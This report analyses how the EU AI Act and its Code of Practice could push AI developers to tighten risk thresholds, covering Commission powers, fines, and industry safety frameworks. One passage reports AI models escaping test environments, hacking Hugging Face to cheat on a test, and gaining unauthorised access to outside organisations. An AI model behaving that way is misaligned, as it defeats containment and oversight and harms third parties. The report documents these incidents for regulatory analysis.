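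These scores are weak evidence of the Code's effect and are closer to a baseline, because some of the frameworks are older than the Code. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates OpenAI's version to April 2025 and Anthropic's to May. SaferAI did rate the versions that xAI and Google published in August and September 2025, but it finished before the main revisions of 2026. It also rated Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework, which SaferAI considered less comprehensive.

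The sample also includes companies that the safety and security chapter does not bind in practice. Meta did not sign, and Cohere signed but has no known model above 10^25 FLOP. SaferAI read only public frameworks, so it could not credit companies for anything they had told the AI Office in confidence. Its criteria resemble parts of the Code, but it left a closer comparison to future work.

The standard is also deliberately demanding. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would still score only 54 per cent overall, with 75 per cent for governance and 39 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds. SaferAI's explanation is that companies could copy governance practices from older industries but mostly haven't, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If that is right, new rules on who is responsible for risk could produce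 results sooner than new rules on measuring it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks, for which Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Mistral, which signed the whole Code, received an F and had no published framework.

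The institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but concluded that these had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who could stop a release. The institute advised OpenAI, Google and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, which Measure 4.1 already requires of OpenAI and Google, the two signatories. Almost a year after the Code, the panel evidently still found their public thresholds too vague.

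The timing limits this evidence too. OpenAI published its new framework only six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and xAI's revision came out later in June. The index also isn't fully independent of SaferAI's study. It uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, although its own panel decides the grades.

METR's December 2025 comparison is simpler, because it records whether a framework contains a given element without grading it. METR found that all 12 frameworks described safeguards for deployment, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven dealt with drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, which the Code requires. xAI's framework was among the five that did not, even though xAI had signed the safety chapter. Repeating this count with the 2026 frameworks would help show whether the Code's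 testing requirements have spread.

### Why more reports do not make companies easy to compare

The AI Office can receive a detailed report from every developer and still be unable to tell whose threshold is strictest. In its October 2026 report, for example, GovAI found biological-risk evaluations very hard to compare.

Suppose one company reports that novices succeed at a laboratory task twice as often with its model as with the internet, and another reports that its model outperforms most virologists on a written test. Both results are worrying, but readers cannot tell from them which model is more dangerous or which company would add safeguards first.

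GovAI identified two further gaps. Evaluations mostly cover the version of a model that ordinary customers use, and companies pay less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, which can give vetted users capabilities that others lack. The AI Office also knows little about how companies monitor worrying biological findings, report them to decision-makers and respond to them, before and after a release.

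The GovAI report makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access programmes
- set up processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting incidents after release
- report how well safeguards work and how hard they are to defeat
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report in a standard format how much a model helps with biological tasks.

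The last two recommendations, a standard measure of help and a named response at each level, would do most to make thresholds comparable. The AI Office could then see when one company restricts access at a point where another does nothing, though it would still have to decide which company was right. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

A standard format would not remove every hidden choice. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Counting refusals this way makes the model more likely to reach a threshold. If another company counted them as failures, its models could reach the same written threshold much later.

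OpenAI disclosed this choice but did not present it as a judgement about which error is worse. To make such judgements public, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make them. Each company would state what it chose at each point and why, and the AI Office could look for outliers. The proposal would not require companies to choose the cautious option.

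### How documentation could make thresholds stricter

Having to describe its decisions to a regulator can change how a company makes them. The best evidence for this concerns risk estimates. SaferAI found that none of the 12 frameworks it rated published probability or severity scores for the company's risk scenarios. The Code requires signatories to estimate both, and OpenAI now reports doing so for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI may have made private estimates before, but the requirement has at least made them a formal part of its process. A company that has estimated a high chance of disaster will also find it harder to defend a lax threshold to its own staff and to the AI Office.

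A written threshold can also commit a company to a definition of danger before it knows how a valuable new model will perform. OpenAI chooses in advance the test scores that would indicate a new risk tier. It also reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. This suggests that a written threshold can affect what a company does, although OpenAI had such thresholds before the Code.

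xAI's history shows how a precommitment can fail. According to SaferAI, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI had agreed to the safety chapter by then. The Code's changelog rule makes a quiet deletion of this kind harder, at least for a company that takes the duty seriously.

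Comparison with competitors may add pressure. SaferAI argues that once one company has committed to a measure, it is harder for others to call it impractical. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. For example, G42, an Emirati company, commits to annual external audits, and the chipmaker NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. If the AI Office found similar differences in the confidential files, it could ask a leading developer why it does less than a smaller one.

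Public rankings have had mixed results, and a company can ignore a poor ranking if its customers and investors do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the institute credited it with a framework that explains its risks and threat models in more detail. It is unclear whether earlier rankings prompted that work, and Meta had not signed the Code. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the institute's survey.

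Legal liability could give written thresholds more force. Under California's law, a developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is unclear. The AI Act also allows fines for giving the Commission misleading information. Employees are often in the best position to notice a breach, and METR lists whistleblower protections among the subjects of the Code's safety chapter. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its voluntary policy. No public case shows a developer tightening a threshold to avoid liability.

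### How documentation could make them looser

The same liability gives companies a reason to promise less. If a regulator can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company can reduce that risk by writing commitments that leave it more discretion.

xAI and Google made their frameworks vaguer in versions published soon after the Code. In its February 2025 draft, xAI wrote that it "would" take various steps, but in the August version it often wrote "may" instead. It also dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards, and changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it might do so. In September, Google removed a numerical benchmark from its threshold for automated AI research and replaced the names of the internal councils that reviewed its decisions with "appropriate governance function".

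The timing fits the theory that legal duties encourage cautious drafting, but neither company is known to have given that reason. Commercial pressure could explain the changes equally well. SaferAI notes that a company may simplify its public text while keeping or even strengthening its internal practice. The AI Office, unlike the public, should be able to tell these cases apart because it has access to the unredacted framework.

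Under OpenAI's framework, safety staff can propose changes, but the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Some of the framework's wording is more cautious than the Code's. The Code requires lighter tests at set points between full assessments, while OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" conduct them. OpenAI also writes that it "may" obtain outside input, although the Code requires outside evaluators unless an exception applies. OpenAI is still bound by the stricter requirements because it signed the Code, but journalists and researchers would find little in its published wording to hold it to.

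Legal oversight can also make a safety framework harder to neglect. OpenAI promises to assess its framework at least once a year and to write a remediation plan for any failure to follow the Code. The board of its Irish subsidiary, the legal provider of its models in the EU, has to oversee systemic risk. A safety team that wanted more time for testing could cite these duties to colleagues who wanted to release a model sooner.

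A more serious concern is that companies are disclosing more while committing to less. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The Code probably did not cause the retreat, since Meta never signed it and Anthropic blames competition, but new reporting duties did not prevent it either.

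Anthropic is the clearest example, because it publishes its Risk Reports but has withdrawn its promise to stop unilaterally. The public can therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic is taking, but is less able to predict when it would refuse to take one.

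## Can the Commission make a company move its threshold?

The European Commission can tell a company to add safeguards to a model or take it off the EU market, and it can impose large fines. It has no express power to set a company's risk threshold, so to make a company change it, the Commission would have to show that the threshold leaves a systemic risk without adequate mitigation. By 6 December 2026, it had asked companies about security, outside testing and monitoring, and had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke out of test environments. It was not known to have challenged the level of any threshold.

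### Information requests and evaluations

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They come from four articles of the AI Act: *Article 91* on information requests, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. The Commission publishes the Act online with the 2026 amendments marked.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Signatories already have to send their safety frameworks, so a request would be most useful for getting the supporting material, such as raw test scores or the reasons for choosing one tier over a lower one. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline in its request. The company remains responsible for a misleading answer even if its lawyers wrote it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can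 now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board of member states. The Office can do this to judge compliance when the company's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can also bring in independent experts.

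The Commission set out the details on 20 July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Evaluators can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and access to the servers that run it. Their access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for the company to train its next model on the test questions.

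The Commission has to consider whether the experts it chooses have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. The Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators, so many of the most experienced testers probably have such contracts. The regulation does not exclude them automatically, but the Commission may have to accept less independence to get experienced experts.

### Corrective measures and fines

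Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. That clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can require mitigation measures for a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The article calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

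The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting a measure. If the company offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health or another public interest and the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. This is probably its only power fast enough to stop a release that is days away.

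The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 40 billion,

3% × EUR 40 billion = EUR 1.2 billion

This is more than EUR 15 million, so the maximum is EUR 1.2 billion, or about eleven days of sales. The EUR 15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below EUR 500 million.

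The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. The company has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it ends, so a company could not escape a fine by keeping an unlawful threshold for more than five years.

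For a large company, losing access to the market could cost far more than a fine. If the company in the example earned 15 per cent of its turnover in the EU, those sales would be worth EUR 6 billion a year, five times the maximum fine. If lowering a threshold would delay an important model and cost the company EUR 2 billion, the maximum fine would be cheaper than complying, but the Commission could then restrict the model as well.

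### Could the Commission reject a tier as too permissive?

Any legal case against a tier has to start from Article 55, which requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The word "appropriate" comes from Measure 4.1 of the voluntary Code, not from that duty, so a tier that isn't appropriate does not automatically break the Act. The Commission would have to show that because the tier was too high, the company released a dangerous model without the safeguards it needed.

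The invented company Birch, for example, has a single cyber tier, set at 40-hour hacking challenges. It sells a model that solves half of the 12-hour challenges, but it doesn't use the identity checks and filters that its competitor Alder applies to an equally capable model.

The AI Office could first ask Birch for its test results and its evidence that the model helps defenders as much as attackers. If the answer was inadequate, the office could have experts test whether amateurs can use the model to attack European hospitals. If the experts found that amateurs could, the Commission would have grounds for a serious and substantiated concern and could require Birch to add identity checks and filters.

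Birch could add these safeguards to this one model and leave its 40-hour tier unchanged. But the Commission could raise the same objection to Birch's next model, so the tier would no longer do much to spare Birch from adding safeguards. The Commission could therefore lower a company's threshold in practice without ruling that the written threshold was too high.

The Commission has no equally direct way to order Birch to rewrite the tier. The compliance clause in Article 93 leaves out Article 55, so the Commission could use it to demand a missing copyright policy but not a better tier. Recital 164 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly links mitigation measures to "identified systemic risks". The Commission could instead fine Birch for breaching Article 55 or restrict the model, and neither step expressly requires an evaluation first. But EU measures must be proportionate,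 and a court would be unlikely to let the Commission withdraw a model over a disputed tier if nobody had tested the model and identity checks might have been enough.

A binding commitment could change the tier itself. During a structured dialogue, Birch might offer to apply safeguards to any model that solves ten-hour challenges, and the Commission could make that offer binding. Article 93 refers to commitments "to implement mitigation measures", which fits a threshold that triggers safeguards better than a test score alone. If Birch broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen any fine proceedings it had closed. The new threshold would apply only to Birch, but other companies would probably treat it as a sign of what the Commission expects.

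Birch would have a good defence if the dispute reached court. The Commission and the AI Board approved a Code that lets companies choose their tiers, after its drafters dropped the common scale in the second draft. Birch could add that the concern is not substantiated, because experts disagree about whether such models help attackers more than defenders. It could also deny negligence, because no authority had published a stricter level.

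A written objection from the AI Office would greatly weaken the argument about negligence. If Birch kept the tier after a reasoned warning and criminals then used the model against hospitals, it could hardly claim not to have foreseen the danger. Such an objection can therefore put legal pressure on a company to change its threshold without ordering it to do so.

### What the Commission's guidance adds

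The Commission has not published guidance on how high a tier may be. The nearest example of how it might interpret the Code is its October 2026 report on Commitment 8, which uses two principles of EU law that would support opposite sides in a dispute over tiers. One is *effet utile*, which favours the interpretation that makes a rule effective. The AI Office could argue that if any measurable tier counted as appropriate, Measure 4.1 would achieve very little. The other is proportionality, which Birch could use to argue that Alder's level would keep useful tools from honest customers for a small gain in safety.

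In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to reserve marginal-risk clauses for exceptional circumstances. This limits when a company may relax a threshold, but not where the company initially sets it.

The Commission could probably move thresholds most easily by issuing more specific guidance. For example, it could say that models able to complete eight-hour hacking challenges normally need identity checks. Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety and security chapter in line with AI Office guidance, so they would have to explain any departure from it. They could still challenge the guidance, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

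### The first requests and the incidents behind the investigations

The Commission's first cases arose from two incidents in summer 2026. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

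On 31 July, senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The AI Office sent providers its first formal information requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, adds that the office launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

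Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). These subjects affect how well a company can tell that a model has reached a threshold and contain the model afterwards.

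Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel had held a special meeting five days earlier, which covered loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that help build better ones, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The panel can issue an alert that leads to an evaluation, but it does not appear to have done so publicly.

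By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that this was still the position on 6 December. The Commission had not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine under these powers.

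As far as is publicly known, none of these steps has concerned the level of a risk threshold. The question about changes to risk assessment comes closest, because a company could answer it by describing a stricter threshold for loss of control. The incidents could also give the Commission evidence against an existing threshold. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control requires, among other things, that a model can reliably evade several kinds of testing. If OpenAI had classed the models that hacked Hugging Face as below that tier, the AI Office could ask whether the tier is set too high to catch dangerous behaviour that has already happened. OpenAI could answer that one escape doesn't show a reliable ability, and that its containment failed but its threshold was sound.

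### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the incidents fall outside the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that two of the Act's articles exclude models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and legal experts argued in October that the Commission therefore has no authority over them.

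The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stan also describes Sol, one of the two OpenAI models, as the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could not easily claim an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market.

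The Commission might also rely on its view of internal use. In its 2024 question-and-answer document, it says that a company can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A company could reply that running a test is different from putting a system into service, and the Court of Justice has not settled the point.

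The companies could also argue from timing. Both incidents became public before 2 August 2026, at a time when the Commission could not yet impose fines and had promised leniency to signatories still putting the Code into practice. But the duties in Article 55 had already applied for almost a year, and the promise concerned commitments that a company was carrying out in good faith.

The scope of the exemption matters most for thresholds on loss of control and automated AI research, because those dangers can arise inside a company before any customer has access to the model. If the exemption covers all testing, the Commission could enforce those thresholds only once the model was on the market. A threshold for biological weapons would be less affected, since the main danger there comes from users.

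### Staff, verification and American pressure

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. Earlier that year, Virkkunen said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, a broader group than the unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit has about five people for each company, counting Meta and the signatories that probably have models with systemic risk. This may be enough to read every Model Report carefully, but hardly enough to repeat the main tests on each new model.

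The Commission therefore plans to rely on its scientific panel and on specialist AI safety firms (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). It competes with private companies for the same experts. It also faces competing demands on its time. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to align its work with the Commission's regulation of online platforms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against spending enforcement resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control, at the expense of fundamental rights. In November, she became co-chair of the forum that advises the Commission on the Act.

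Because the AI Office has a small staff, it depends heavily on what companies tell it. The three organisations that wrote to EU leaders in November wanted the Commission to be ready to go beyond requesting information and to evaluate models, remove them from the market and issue fines. The legal powers to check a company's claims already exist, since evaluators can ask for as much access as employees have, but finding enough people to use those powers is difficult. A dispute over a threshold would be particularly demanding, because the AI Office would need to test a model well enough to challenge the developer's interpretation of the model's abilities.

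One proposal is to give independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In a *Call for participants* published on 27 November, the European Commission's AI Office announced an online workshop on these "embedded evaluations" for January 2027. The workshop may discuss access to incident records and to models that a company uses only internally, as well as the evaluators' right to publish their findings.

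Embedded evaluators could see how a company applies its threshold in practice, including decisions that never appear in a Model Report. They might notice that staff stopped testing just before a model reached a tier, or that an internal model had passed the tier months earlier. But the workshop does not create a right of access, and long contracts could make evaluators reluctant to criticise the company that lets them in. The AI Office plans to ask about safeguards such as rotating individual evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods.

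Political pressure from the United States may also make the Commission cautious. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests", as it had when the Commission enforced its digital market rules. The Commission would find it harder to answer this complaint in a dispute over a threshold, where it would be restricting an American product on the basis of a contested judgement about future harm, than in a case about a model that has already hacked other organisations.

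This pressure may ease. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and that the EU hopes a weaker Donald Trump will make a global agreement on AI more likely. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Trump still runs the American administration, which would respond to any fine.

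### Would the EU lose its leverage over the strongest models?

If companies keep their best models for their own research, as the AI Futures blog predicts, the EU's enforcement powers will weaken. A company that had almost stopped selling products would have little turnover, so its maximum fine would be small compared with its spending on AI. It might refuse to pay, perhaps citing national security, or leave the EU altogether. It would not need to stay for European data centres, since the EU has less than 7 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to the post. The post concludes that only a company's home government could realistically enforce rules on it while companies are keeping their best models to themselves.

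The argument depends on companies giving up most of their sales, but for now the size of the European market gives them a strong reason to stay. Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets while companies finish their compliance work. If delays are usually that short, most companies will probably accept them.

A company could also keep its newest model out of Europe and go on selling older ones there. It would still have to manage the older models' risks, and the limit on its fines would still depend on worldwide turnover. The AI Office would not receive a Model Report on the newest model, but AI Futures suggests that officials might infer a secret model's existence from indirect evidence, including the company's own forecasts of when it will reach the next tier.

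Some effects of the Code could outlast the EU's leverage. The authors expect companies to keep their safety teams, threat models and security measures, and perhaps their partnerships with outside evaluators. They add that the documents companies wrote for the AI Office would be ready if the US government suddenly needed them. This is a good reason to expect the Code's influence on testing and security to last. A threshold is easier to abandon, because a company can raise it by editing a document and has more to gain from doing so when its next model is more valuable.
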